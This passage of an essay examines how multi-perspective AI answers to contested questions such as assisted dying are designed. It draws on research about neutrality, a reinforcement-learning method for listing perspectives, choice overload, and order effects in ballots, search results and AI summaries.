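Opponents make up 20% of the invented public, yet they could get anywhere from 14% to 50% of the answer, depending on how the designer divides the space. Proportional space reflects what people think, but popularity doesn't make an argument better. Equal space for each view gives a minority a proper hearing, but each side's share depends on how finely the designer divides the views. The two-sided format is easy to follow, but its designer has to decide where to put the 12% who are waiting for better palliative care. Counting them as opponents, because they reject a change now, doubles the opponents' proportional share after the 10% cut from 14% to 28%.

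A measure that only checks whether a view appears will miss all of this, so *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* records separately whether a response mentions a value and what proportion of its sentences discuss it.

### Wording and the closing sentence

One answer can argue for a view much more strongly than another in the same number of words. "Some people worry about abuse" is a fair label for the fourth view but a poor argument for it. A stronger version would say that a dying woman who depends on her relatives may feel she owes them her death, and that a doctor who meets her twice may never find out. A designer who makes the case for legalisation this concretely but only labels the case against it favours legalisation, even though the answer includes both sides. The designer also has to choose a name for the practice, which many opponents call assisted suicide.

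The closing sentence can make an otherwise balanced answer favor one view. When the question is what the law should be, "Ultimately, this is a deeply personal decision" fits the first view much better than the fourth, even though it sounds neutral. "The challenge is to find the right safeguards" implies that some safeguards would be enough. "Reasonable people disagree" is safer, although some believers would reject even that. If the designer leaves out the closing sentence, the answer ends with the last view, and the order of views can also influence readers.

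### How one training method settles these choices

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to list perspectives even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

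The data come from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 values, rights and duties that ChatGPT wrote for about 31,000 everyday situations and human annotators assessed. Fu and colleagues found that more than half of the situations contained perspectives that repeated one another. They removed the repetitions and discarded situations left with only one or two perspectives. Another model, Qwen3-14B, then wrote extra perspectives for 3,284 situations so that each had at least five, and people reviewed the additions. Fu and colleagues call the results "human reference perspectives", although language models wrote nearly all of them.

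To detect distinct perspectives, a small language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A perspective in an answer matches a reference perspective if each is the other's closest counterpart and their similarity is at least 0.70. The program then sets the pair aside so that it can't count one sentence twice. In a test with paraphrased perspectives, this method found all the correct pairs 94.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the best of the larger language models that Fu and colleagues tried as judges.

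The reward for an answer a is

R(a) = α_cov · r_cov(a) + α_uniq · r_uniq(a) + R_fmt(a).

Here r_cov is the fraction of reference perspectives that the answer matches, and r_uniq is the fraction of the answer's perspectives that are distinct from one another. R_fmt rewards the required layout. In training, Fu and colleagues replaced the first two terms with stepped scores, worth up to 1.5 points for coverage and 0.3 for uniqueness, while the layout is worth up to 0.2.

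Because the score rises in steps, an answer earns all 1.5 points once it covers 80% of the references. If the references were the five views that meet a 5% threshold, an answer could leave out the view that life is sacred and still score the maximum of 2.0. It could also add two distinct views that nobody holds without losing points. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking both coverage and validity, which is the share of listed views that people actually support. This answer's validity would be only 0.67, because people support four of the six views it lists.

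The trained models did well by the method's own criteria. Fu and colleagues had a separate model estimate how strongly each answer supported the reference perspectives. The trained version of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, averaged 47.2 out of 100. The untrained version scored 27.3 when the prompt asked for multiple perspectives, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. Training also made answers shorter. A trained model with three billion parameters averaged 327 tokens (words or parts of words), while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B averaged 897. Without the reward for uniqueness, answers kept growing during training.

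The comparison with GPT-5.4 probably makes the trained models look better than they are, because they had learned from the same kind of reference list that the test used. The prompt for GPT-5.4 suggested historical, technical and economic viewpoints, among others, whereas the references were mostly values, rights and duties. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, 0.441 to 0.428, on the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which uses opinions that people wrote themselves. Fu and colleagues had changed this benchmark so that its automated judge checked whether the response contained one clear perspective that matched a person's opinion, instead of whether the whole response represented that person.

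The method settles most of the judgments that a designer would face with assisted dying. ChatGPT, rather than a population, supplies the relevant values. The method requires at least five perspectives but no minimum level of support for them, so a daughter asking about a care home would presumably get five even if fewer considerations mattered in her case. The similarity threshold determines what counts as the same view. Every reference perspective carries equal weight, however common or rare the conviction. Every perspective also has to begin "In the perspective of", followed by a label, so one sample answer describes abstaining from alcohol as "important for some Christians". A Christian who thinks drinking is wrong for everybody would not recognise that as her belief.

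The reward does not measure how strongly an answer puts each case. In another sample, a trained model was asked about playing video games when there is no work to do. It gave ten perspectives, seven of them broadly favourable. It wrote that people "have a right to enjoy their free time", but that "some may argue" they have a duty to be responsible or to contribute to society. That phrase appears only on the unfavourable side. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the original data may lean towards the values of majority groups.

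### Why neutrality may be impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that this ideal itself rests on values, and that doing nothing isn't neutral, because inaction tends to favour the stronger side. They add that nobody can confirm that neutrality has been achieved, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and outsiders can't see a designer's real intentions. There are also technical obstacles. Training data and human feedback carry biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a biased answer, because its output is partly random.

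These arguments differ in strength. People can have intentions that nobody can verify, so the point about confirming success is a reason for caution rather than a proof of impossibility. The point about inaction works well for governments but less well for a single conversation. A chatbot that refuses once to discuss assisted dying hardly strengthens an existing ban, although the same refusal to millions of people might. The argument about values is the hardest to rebut, because listing views already assumes that people should hear the other side, and not everyone accepts that about every question.

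Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend approximating neutrality and offer eight ways to do so. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, set out all reasonable views, or take a position and label its bias. Across a whole system, developers can give everyone the same answer, mirror each user's leanings, or publish what they know about the model's biases. Society can also have many models with different leanings, so that users can choose among them or compare them.

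Fisher and colleagues' list of ways to approximate neutrality is useful partly because its items conflict. If a Catholic and a humanist ask about assisted dying, a uniform system gives them the same answer and a mirroring system gives them different ones, yet the list includes both approaches. Users therefore learn little when a company calls its model "neutral" unless it also explains which approximation it means.

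### Neutral in aim, justification or effect

Political philosophers distinguish three ways a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and these distinctions also apply to a list of views. A list is neutral in aim if its designer doesn't intend to promote one view over another. It is neutral in justification if the designer defends it without relying on the claim that one way of life is better. It is neutral in effect if it leaves no view better or worse off than its rivals.

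A designer who adopts a 10% threshold for including a view in order to keep answers short has a neutral aim, and also a neutral justification if brevity is the only reason. Neither would be neutral if the designer adopted the threshold to remove the religious view, even though users would read the same answer. The effect is uneven in both cases, because only some people's views are left out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside. It is a strange goal for a chatbot too, because if one argument is better than another, a fair presentation should persuade more people of it, and a designer could equalise the effects only by weakening the better argument. But ignoring effects would excuse a format that systematically moved readers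 in one direction, as long as the designer meant well. A more sensible aim is to remove effects unrelated to the quality of the arguments, such as those of order or unequal space.

Neutrality of justification looks more achievable, and Fisher and colleagues allow that it may be possible for someone who accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance. The Stanford Encyclopedia, crediting Raz, also distinguishes not taking sides from keeping ideals out of one's justification. One popular defence of lists achieves only the first. A designer might give every view on assisted dying equal space because people live better when they choose for themselves. This takes no side on assisted dying, but the reason is an ideal of the good life, and somebody who values obedience to a religious tradition may reject it. A defence that appeals to the limits of the designer's own knowledge would be closer to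 neutral.

The political philosopher Alan Patten proposes neutrality of treatment as an alternative to neutrality of effects and of intentions. Roughly, this means the state should be equally accommodating towards rival ideas of the good. For a list of views, that suggests applying the same rules to each view and giving each the same help. But it leaves open whether equal treatment is owed to views or to the people who hold them. In the example, opponents would get 25% of the text if it is owed to views and 14% if it is owed to people.

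### Smaller, disclosed or fairly chosen influence

Defenders of multi-perspective answers can accept all this and reply that some kinds of influence are better than others. A designer's influence might be better because it is smaller, because the designer discloses it, or because users have a say in it.

The claim that a list has less influence needs a baseline. One possible baseline is public opinion, with each view getting space in proportion to its share of the invented public. Total variation distance, a standard measure, can show how far a list departs from this baseline. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, so a score of 0 means that they match exactly. Another possible baseline is equal space for all six views.

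| Answer | Distance from public opinion | Distance from equal space for all six views |
|---|---|---|
| Only "legal, with few conditions" | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| That view and "illegal, to protect vulnerable people", half each | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Four views, equal space | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Four views, in proportion to support | 0.10 | 0.39 |

The single view is furthest from both baselines, which supports the defenders. But the best format depends on the baseline, so a designer who claims to have minimised influence has already chosen one. Space on the page is also only a rough guide to the effect on readers. People may find it easier to discount a model's openly stated opinion than a selection of views that looks complete.

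Disclosure would help with that last problem, but probably less than its supporters hope. Fisher and colleagues cite earlier research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when they knew about the bias. They propose a political "nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings and where they might come from, but leave open who should decide what goes on it. A more specific notice seems more useful to someone reading a single answer. If she reads "These are the views that at least 10% of British adults hold," she knows that less common views exist and that she can ask for them, whereas a general warning that the model may be biased gives her nothing to ask about.

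The third reply is the most ambitious, since it would take the decisions away from the designer. One way to attempt this is with Polis, an open-source platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's, while software sorts the voters into opinion groups. Governments have used it for consultations, and Anthropic used it with about a thousand American adults to help draft principles for a language model. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers and developers made choices throughout the process. Organisers wrote a median of 23 statements per conversation before anyone voted. They also rejected about 45% of participants' statements, though a few large conversations account for much of that figure.

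Some choices are built into the software too. It looks for two to five groups, so it searches for a division even among people who largely agree. For several years it also gave popular statements priority for display. After ten votes, all else equal, a statement that everybody liked had 121 times the priority of one that everybody disliked. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number of groups matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations.

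Participation therefore moves some of the designer's judgments to other people and also requires new ones. It can still be an improvement. Gelauff could find these problems because the code and much of the data were public, which is rarely true of a chatbot's training. The choice of procedure also matters to participants. In a randomised trial he cites, people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis. But votes can't settle everything, since a majority that sets the minimum level of support could set it just above the size of a minority it dislikes.

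Under a fair procedure, designers would set the rules before seeing which views would be excluded, publish those rules, and apply them to every comparable question. A 10% threshold would still exclude the believer's view from the answer on assisted dying, but she could check that it also excluded the view of the 3% who think the law should not be involved. If the designers had made an exception for them and not for her, she would have good reason to complain.

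## Experiments on the number of options

Adding a view to an answer represents more people, but it also gives the reader more to weigh. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied a similar trade-off in shops and laboratories since 2000. They use the term "choice overload" for a fall in satisfaction, confidence or willingness to choose as the number of options grows. Their findings conflict, and hardly any concern questions of value.

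### The jam study

In the best-known experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table near the entrance of Draeger's, an upmarket grocery in Menlo Park, California. Iyengar later wrote that she had often left this shop with nothing because she couldn't choose one mustard or olive oil from hundreds. Every few hours the researchers switched the display between 24 jams and six. Shoppers could taste as many as they liked, and everyone who came to the table got a coupon for $1 off a jam. According to UCF's *Resources*, a set of university course notes, the researchers left out the most popular flavours, such as strawberry, to encourage people to try something new.

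About 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display, compared with 40% at the small one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the small one. So about two of every 100 passers-by bought a jam at the large display, and 12 did at the small one.

Iyengar and Lepper found similar effects with chocolates and with essay topics. People who picked a chocolate from a set of 30 rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average, while those who picked from six rated theirs 6.3. The essay experiment is more relevant here because its options were ideas. Students offered six topics were more likely to hand in an essay than those offered 30 (74% compared with 60%), and their essays were better.

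The jam result has not replicated well. Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the study in an upmarket German supermarket with 504 people, about twice the original number, and found no harm from the larger display. Two attempts to repeat the chocolate study, one with chocolates and one with jelly beans, also failed to reproduce its result. Collins argues in *Not the jam study again* that people should stop telling the jam story or heavily qualify it.

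### The dispute between meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in total. The small sets had seven options on average and the large ones 34. For each comparison they calculated a standard measure of the size of an effect:

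d = (mean for the small set − mean for the large set) / pooled standard deviation

They converted results about whether people chose at all to the same scale. A positive d means choice overload, and a negative d means people did better with more options. The original jam study has a d of 0.77.

The average effect across all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so any average harm from having more options is small. But the results varied a great deal, and Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that 68% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. They also found that published experiments were more likely to report overload than unpublished ones, and that newer experiments were less likely to report it than older ones. The number of options in the large set did not predict the result.

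Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2010), in *Choice Overload*, replied that such an average isn't informative, because the interesting question is when overload occurs, not whether it does. For example, in one of Alexander Chernev's own chocolate experiments, a larger set helped people who already had a clear idea of what they wanted (d = −0.36) and harmed people who did not (d = 0.72). The two effects average 0.18, which doesn't describe either group.

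Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) tested this objection on their data in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*. They removed every condition in which people had clear preferences, which should hide overload, or were short of time, which should increase it. The average effect across the remaining 56 conditions was 0.04. When they also removed their own experiments, it rose to 0.14, but the confidence interval still included zero. They warned that no result could count against choice overload if its defenders keep adding requirements for when it should occur.

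Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman then carried out the kind of analysis they had asked for, pooling 99 observations from 7,202 participants in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (2015). Overload was more likely when the set was complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or they wanted to save effort. Once the analysis accounted for these moderators (conditions that change the size of an effect), the overall effect of a larger set was significant.

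The two groups disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that some experiments found large harms and others large benefits. The 2011 reply makes it unlikely that strong overload is common but hidden by averaging. After the 2015 analysis, it is also hard to dismiss every positive result as a fluke. For chatbot design, a general rule that more options are worse has little support, and the conditions matter much more.

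### A peak that moves

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, offer an explanation of why the experiments disagree. They treat satisfaction with a set of X options as the benefits of variety minus the costs of choosing:

U(X) = B(X) − C(X)

Both the benefits and the costs grow with the number of options. If the costs eventually grow faster, satisfaction rises to a peak and then falls. Most experiments compare only two set sizes, so they cannot show the peak. Suppose satisfaction is highest at eight options for novices and 12 for experts, and falls at the same rate on either side. An experiment that compares six options with 14 would find that novices are happier with six and experts with 14, so whether it reports choice overload would depend on whom it tests.

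Zhang and Xu tested this idea by examining how much the published results varied. If circumstances move the peak, results should vary most among experiments with set sizes near it, because a small shift there can turn a benefit into a harm. They proved, under some assumptions, that results would not vary this way if there were no peak or if the peak never moved. In most of the data Chernev and colleagues had pooled, results varied most when an experiment's two set sizes averaged between 10 and 12.

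This is clever but indirect evidence for choice overload. The method can't show where the peak lies for a particular person or how far it moves. The peak also seems to differ between settings. In an online experiment that Zhang and Xu reanalysed, 611 people chose from between 12 and 72 chocolates. Average satisfaction was highest between 24 and 50, although the original researchers found no significant overload. If peaks for products are usually at ten options or more, a list of two to six views would normally be short enough for another view to help. But reading a view takes much longer than looking at a chocolate, so the peak for views could come at a smaller number.

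### Whether questions of value meet the conditions

*On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reviews 49 articles on the conditions for choice overload. It includes only peer-reviewed articles, which probably makes overload look more common than it is, given the earlier finding about unpublished experiments. The review still helps explain what each condition involves.

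A set of options is complex when several are attractive, none is clearly the best, and each has features that the others lack. Contested questions of value nearly always meet this condition. The daughter deciding about a care home can't compare her mother's safety with her mother's independence the way she would compare the battery life of two phones. Misuraca and colleagues report that people became less satisfied and less likely to decide as the number of attractive options grew, but that extra unattractive options had the opposite effect. Overton pluralism may therefore add to the difficulty, because a list of only reasonable views leaves out the ones that would be easy to reject.

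Task difficulty covers how much people have to read about each option, how much time they have, how the options are laid out, and whether they must justify their choice. In an experiment on pencils, a larger set did no harm when the researchers described each pencil by one feature (d = −0.12), but did considerable harm when they described it by six (d = 0.81). Time pressure had a similar effect in an experiment on chocolates, where d was 0.08 without it and 1.21 with it, though only 21 people took part in each condition.

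Each view on the care-home question involves money, safety, family relations and the mother's wishes, so even a short list of views contains a lot to compare. The daughter is also short of time if the hospital is sending her mother home on Friday. Someone who asks whether assisted dying should be legal has nearly as much to read, but can usually take as long as they like.

Whether people are unsure of their preferences depends more on the person than on the question. A Catholic with a settled objection to assisted dying can find her view in a list and ignore the rest, like a shopper who loves apricot jam, while someone who has never thought about the issue can't. The daughter is probably uncertain, or she would have had less reason to ask. But uncertainty alone is not enough to cause overload. In 58 of the 63 conditions that Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled, participants had no strong preferences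 or expertise, and the average effect was still close to zero.

The last condition is people's goals. Overload is more likely when people want to save effort, and Zhang and Xu expect the number of options to matter less to people who are browsing than to people who intend to buy. Nearly all the experiments on this point measured whether people preferred a small or a large set, so they show less about satisfaction after choosing. The distinction still seems useful. A student who wants to understand the debate on assisted dying is browsing and may want more views, while the daughter has to make a decision and may well be tired.

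A care-home question can therefore meet all four conditions, while a question about assisted dying always meets the first but meets the others only for some readers. This suggests that designers should not set one number of views for every contested question, and that they should worry more about personal advice than about politics, even though political questions attract more attention.

Labels might help in both cases. Misuraca and colleagues describe experiments in which people suffered overload when they chose among 24 mobile phones without brand names, but not when the phones carried well-known brands. Labels such as "Catholic teaching" or "disability rights groups" could serve as a similar shortcut on a list of views. But readers might then choose a group they like instead of considering its argument.

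### Having to justify a choice

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2009), in *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, tried to produce overload in a series of experiments with 598 participants. They varied the size of the sets, how well known the options were, and the country, and they measured people's expertise and their tendency to search for the best possible option. The only factor that produced overload was having to justify the choice, which is one part of task difficulty.

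In the relevant experiments, participants could keep a small sum of money or give it to one charity on a list. The researchers counted keeping the money as making no choice. In Germany, the researchers asked donors to write down why they had chosen their charity over the others. Donors in a similar American experiment didn't have to explain their choice.

| Share of participants who donated | 5 charities | 40 charities | 79 or 80 charities |
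|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no justification | 81% | 87% | 87% |
| Germany, written justification | 88% | 72% | 74% |

Donors in Germany also wrote longer explanations when they chose from a longer list, averaging 74 characters with five charities and about 100 with 40. This suggests that a choice from a longer list was harder to defend.

Scheibehenne and colleagues advise caution because they compared separate experiments rather than varying the need for justification within one. The two lists also named different charities, and the Germans had to give up money they had just earned, whereas the Americans were given a dollar to donate. The fall in donations only just reached statistical significance, and 12 of the German donors never wrote a justification.

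Even so, this result is probably more relevant to contested questions than anything else in the research on choice overload. People ask one another for reasons on moral questions, but hardly ever for a choice of jam. The daughter's brother, for example, may want to know why she put their mother's safety above their mother's wish to stay at home. Dworkin described this pressure to justify a choice as one of the drawbacks of having one. A voter who can make up her mind in private about assisted dying is under less of this pressure.

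A list of views might also make a choice easier to justify. The charity lists gave only names and a few words about each organisation's purpose, so donors had to think of reasons themselves. A good multi-perspective answer gives the reasons for each view, and the daughter could repeat them to her brother. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger, or how the effects of two options would differ from those of five.

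Misuraca and colleagues also report that people who had to justify their choice of one option preferred small sets, while people who had to justify their choice of a set preferred large ones. An AI company has to defend its list of perspectives to critics who look for missing views, while the reader has to defend her decision to her family. If the finding applies here, the company will tend to want a longer list than the reader does.

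### What does not carry over from products

This research differs most from AI answers in the number of options. In most of the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled, the small set had five or six options and the large one had between 24 and 30. AI answers usually contain between two and six views, so they resemble the small sets, which researchers used as the comparison without overload. A few experiments used smaller numbers, and one that compared three options with ten found overload (d = 0.48), but only when people had limited time. This result raises some concern about systems like the one Fu and colleagues trained, which gave ten perspectives on playing video games.

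Counting only the options can be misleading, however. Early research on information overload measured load by multiplying the number of options by the number of attributes describing each one. By that measure, six views with four considerations each contain 24 pieces of information, as many as 24 jams that differ only in flavour. Other researchers later criticised this measure and developed better ones, but long descriptions do seem to add to the work, so two dense paragraphs could be more tiring to read than six plain sentences.

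Readers also don't have to choose right away, or at all. In the jam study, leaving without a jam counted as a failure to choose. But someone who reads several views on assisted dying and remains undecided may have understood the question better than someone who settled on one. The daughter has to act eventually, but she can first ask the chatbot another question, talk to her mother, or take time to think. Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that even with products, putting off a choice is sometimes sensible.

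People can also combine views, whereas a shopper with one coupon takes one jar. A reader might think that assisted dying should be legal but that palliative care needs more money first. This may make lists of views easier to handle. But the stakes are higher, because the daughter may regret a bad decision about her mother for years, much longer than anyone would regret a disappointing chocolate.

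These experiments compare many options with few, but a designer often has to decide between showing several views and giving one recommendation. Research on having any choice at all is somewhat closer to that decision, and it mostly favours choice. Misuraca and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who could pick one of six puzzles were more motivated and performed better than students whose puzzles the researchers had picked. But a person who gets a recommendation can still reject it, so this research doesn't settle the question either.

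### One model answer or ten

The closest evidence from AI comes from Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025). *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* examines how people react when they see that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Each of the 19 participants considered one question and read answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in three formats: a single answer, ten answers side by side, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. After each format, participants filled in a standard questionnaire on mental workload.

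Swoopes and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between the formats, but this is weak evidence that ten answers are as easy to read as one. They say that the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference, and that the ten answers may have been too similar to be demanding. They also suspect that participants didn't engage with all the text, since doing so would take more work. Participants had up to four minutes for the ten plain answers, so skimming would have been natural.

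The study also provides little evidence about questions of value, because most participants considered a factual or logical question, such as who invented the light bulb. Only four got the advice question, in which a senior engineer asked for the most effective way to keep a healthy work-life balance. The ten responses were also samples from one model rather than ten perspectives, and participants noticed that much of the advice was the same.

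The four participants welcomed disagreement between answers more on the advice question than on the others, and the researchers suggest that a range of suggestions might be better than a single answer in such cases. One participant trusted the system more when it gave several answers, because there was always something to approve of. That is pleasant, but its benefit is doubtful, since a reader who looks for the view she already agrees with isn't deliberating. Another participant was bothered by the conflict between advice to keep strict working hours and advice to be more flexible. Both reactions seem likely among people who read several views on care homes.

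### Short answers that expand

A designer could try to avoid overload by giving a short answer first and letting readers open the details. An answer on assisted dying might state each view in one sentence, with the arguments, evidence and objections available for each. A reader who only wanted an overview could read only those sentences. The daughter could open the two views that seemed to fit her family.

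Some of the research on products supports this idea. Misuraca and colleagues cite a study in which people felt less overloaded and more satisfied when they saw small sets of options before larger ones than when they saw the larger ones first. They also report that grouping the options reduced overload, even when the groups had meaningless labels such as "A" and "B". An answer could group the views on assisted dying under "change the law" and "keep the law", although not every view fits neatly under either.

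People were more satisfied when they saw all their options together than when they saw them one after another, probably because those who saw them in sequence compared each option with an ideal one they had imagined. A chatbot that gave one view and waited for the user to ask for the next could leave users less satisfied for the same reason. The studies were about choosing from sets of options, not opening hidden text, so they support expandable answers only by analogy.

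The more serious problem is that the designer has to decide what readers see first. If the short version contains the two most popular views and hides the others behind a button, many readers will never see the rest, and the designer has in effect raised the threshold for including a view. It would be fairer to shorten every view equally and hide only the detail. All six views in the invented survey on assisted dying would fit into six sentences, including the view of the 3% who think it isn't a matter for law.

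That would reduce the reading but not make the decision easier. The daughter would still have to weigh safety against independence and explain the result to her brother, and one sentence on each might not give her enough to do either. For her, the short version should probably also list which facts about her mother would favour each course. Designers could test such answers by recording which views people open and whether they can explain the others afterwards. A reader who opens only the view she already holds avoids overload but misses the arguments against it.

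## Experiments on order and placement

An answer that gives every view the same space still has to put one first. Psychologists call it an order effect when the sequence of items changes people's judgments. The effect can favour the first item (primacy) or the last (recency). Researchers have measured order effects on ballots for decades, and more recently on search pages and in AI summaries.

### Why sequence matters

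One cause of primacy is anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. If the daughter first reads that her mother could fall again, she may judge everything that follows by whether it justifies that risk. If the answer began with her mother's wish to stay at home, she might weigh the same facts differently.

People also pay less attention as they move down a list. Miller and Krosnick (1998) explain in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* that people usually look for reasons to choose an option rather than to reject it. They think of fewer reasons to choose later items because they get tired and their short-term memory fills with thoughts about earlier ones. If people can only think of objections, the same process can favour later options (a recency effect), because the first option attracts the most objections. This might happen with the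 care-home question, where every course of action has a painful drawback.

Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, describe reading as a cost. In their model, a voter goes on to the next candidate only if

p · b > c,

where b is how much the voter expects to gain from considering that candidate, p is the chance that a single vote decides the election, and c is the mental effort. Since p is tiny in a large election, many voters stop early. The daughter's decision settles where her mother will live, so for her p is close to 1 and she has good reason to read to the end. Somebody who is merely curious about assisted dying is more like the voter.

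People are more likely to favour the last item in a list when they hear it than when they read it, according to Miller and Krosnick, so the last view might have the advantage in a voice assistant's answer and the first view in a written one. The effect of order also depends on timing. In a 1959 experiment, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell presented students with the two sides of a court case. When a week separated the two sides and the students gave their verdict straight after the second, the second side had the advantage. When the students received both sides together and gave their verdict a week later, the first side had the advantage. Order made no clear difference in the other two combinations.

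A multi-perspective answer presents all its views within a minute or two. If these results carry over, order should matter little to a reader who decides immediately, but the first view should have an advantage if she decides a week later. Experiments that ask for opinions right after reading could therefore underestimate primacy.

### Ballot order

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from elections, because some American states vary the order of candidates' names on the ballot from place to place. Miller and Krosnick studied 118 races in three Ohio counties in 1992. In each successive precinct, officials moved the top name to the bottom of the list, so that each candidate was listed first in roughly the same number of precincts.

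Order made a statistically significant difference in 57 of the races, or 48%. It nearly always helped the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The effect was larger when the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties, when newspapers had hardly covered the race, and when no incumbent was running. In the county that includes Columbus, being listed first made no significant difference for George Bush or Bill Clinton in the presidential race, but it gave two of the candidates for chief justice of the state supreme court about six more points. According to Ohio State University's *Candidates Whose Names Are First On Ballot Receive Election Boost*, 3% of the races could have had a different winner if every precinct had used the same order.

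Ho and Imai examined 80 statewide races in California between 1978 and 2002. State officials there draw the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of names in the first of 80 districts, then rotate the names through the rest. The table shows candidates' average gain, in percentage points, from being listed first rather than anywhere else. In primaries, where a party's supporters choose its candidate, the percentages are of that party's vote.

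| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

In general elections, Ho and Imai detected no effect of ballot order for the two major parties, and the largest effect was in the one nonpartisan race, for the state's head of education. In primaries, where party labels don't help voters tell the candidates apart, being listed first helped everyone. It might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, found a similar effect in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary. In 71 of 79 contests, candidates did best when listed first, and in seven of those the advantage was larger than the winner's margin.

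Researchers still disagree about how much ballot order matters in prominent races. An earlier analysis suggested that being listed first instead of last gained George W. Bush more than nine percentage points in California in 2000. Ho and Imai showed that the districts that listed Bush first also had more registered Republicans, which ballot order can't explain. When first place was compared with all other positions instead of just the last, his advantage fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant. But their estimates for major parties are too imprecise to rule out a gain of just under one point. The American magazine Mother Jones reported estimates for Texas of one or two points in high-profile races and seven to ten in obscure judicial ones.

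The ballot studies suggest that order matters most to people who have little other information to guide their choice. For an answer about assisted dying, these would be the readers without a settled view. The comparison is limited because a multi-perspective answer gives reasons, while a ballot lists names. Reasons could weaken the effect of order by giving readers something better to judge by, or strengthen it by making the answer longer and more tiring to read.

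### Search rankings

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, reports five experiments on search rankings with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the American experiments, participants read short descriptions of two candidates for prime minister of Australia, said which they preferred, and then researched them with a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same web pages, but one group saw pages favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw pages favouring the second, and a third saw a mixture. Participants then stated their preference again.

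In the largest American experiment, the number of people who would vote for the candidate favoured by the search ranking they saw rose by about 37%. This is a relative increase, so if 50 out of 100 people had preferred that candidate before, about 69 would have afterwards. The effect was smaller among Indian voters, who were choosing in a real election between candidates they already knew. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a 2024 replication, reports that other experiments have fully or partly reproduced the effect several times.

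The main criticism concerns what causes the effect. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment with 15 conditions, whose results suggest that order effects may not be responsible. An exploratory analysis suggested that exposure may be responsible instead, with people adopting the majority view among the results they had read.

If eight of the top ten results on assisted dying support legalisation and a reader opens four of those eight, she has read four arguments for one side and none for the other, and their order hardly matters. If Draws and colleagues' explanation is right, order should also matter little in short multi-perspective answers that state each view once, because a reader who finishes one has seen every view. Order could matter more in long answers, because a reader who stops after the second of six views has seen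 only what the designer put at the top. Giving views unequal space could also produce an exposure effect in any order.

What people see first in a longer session may have a similar advantage. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), 1,321 participants made three searches in a row on a debated topic, and most attitude changes came with the first search. A chatbot's first reply might likewise influence users more than its later ones, which would be another reason not to make users ask for each view in turn. But participants may also have changed their minds early because the topic was still new to them.

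### Where an AI summary appears

Two experiments tested the placement of text written by an AI model. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told the model to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

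The summaries added no information to the search results, yet they shifted people's attitudes by almost 0.4 points on a six-point scale, compared with a page without one. Placement mattered less. A summary of harms shifted attitudes about a quarter of a point more at the top than in the middle. For a summary of benefits, the difference was 0.15 points and not statistically significant by itself. The presence of a summary explained about 5% of the variation in attitudes, and its position explained about 0.4%.

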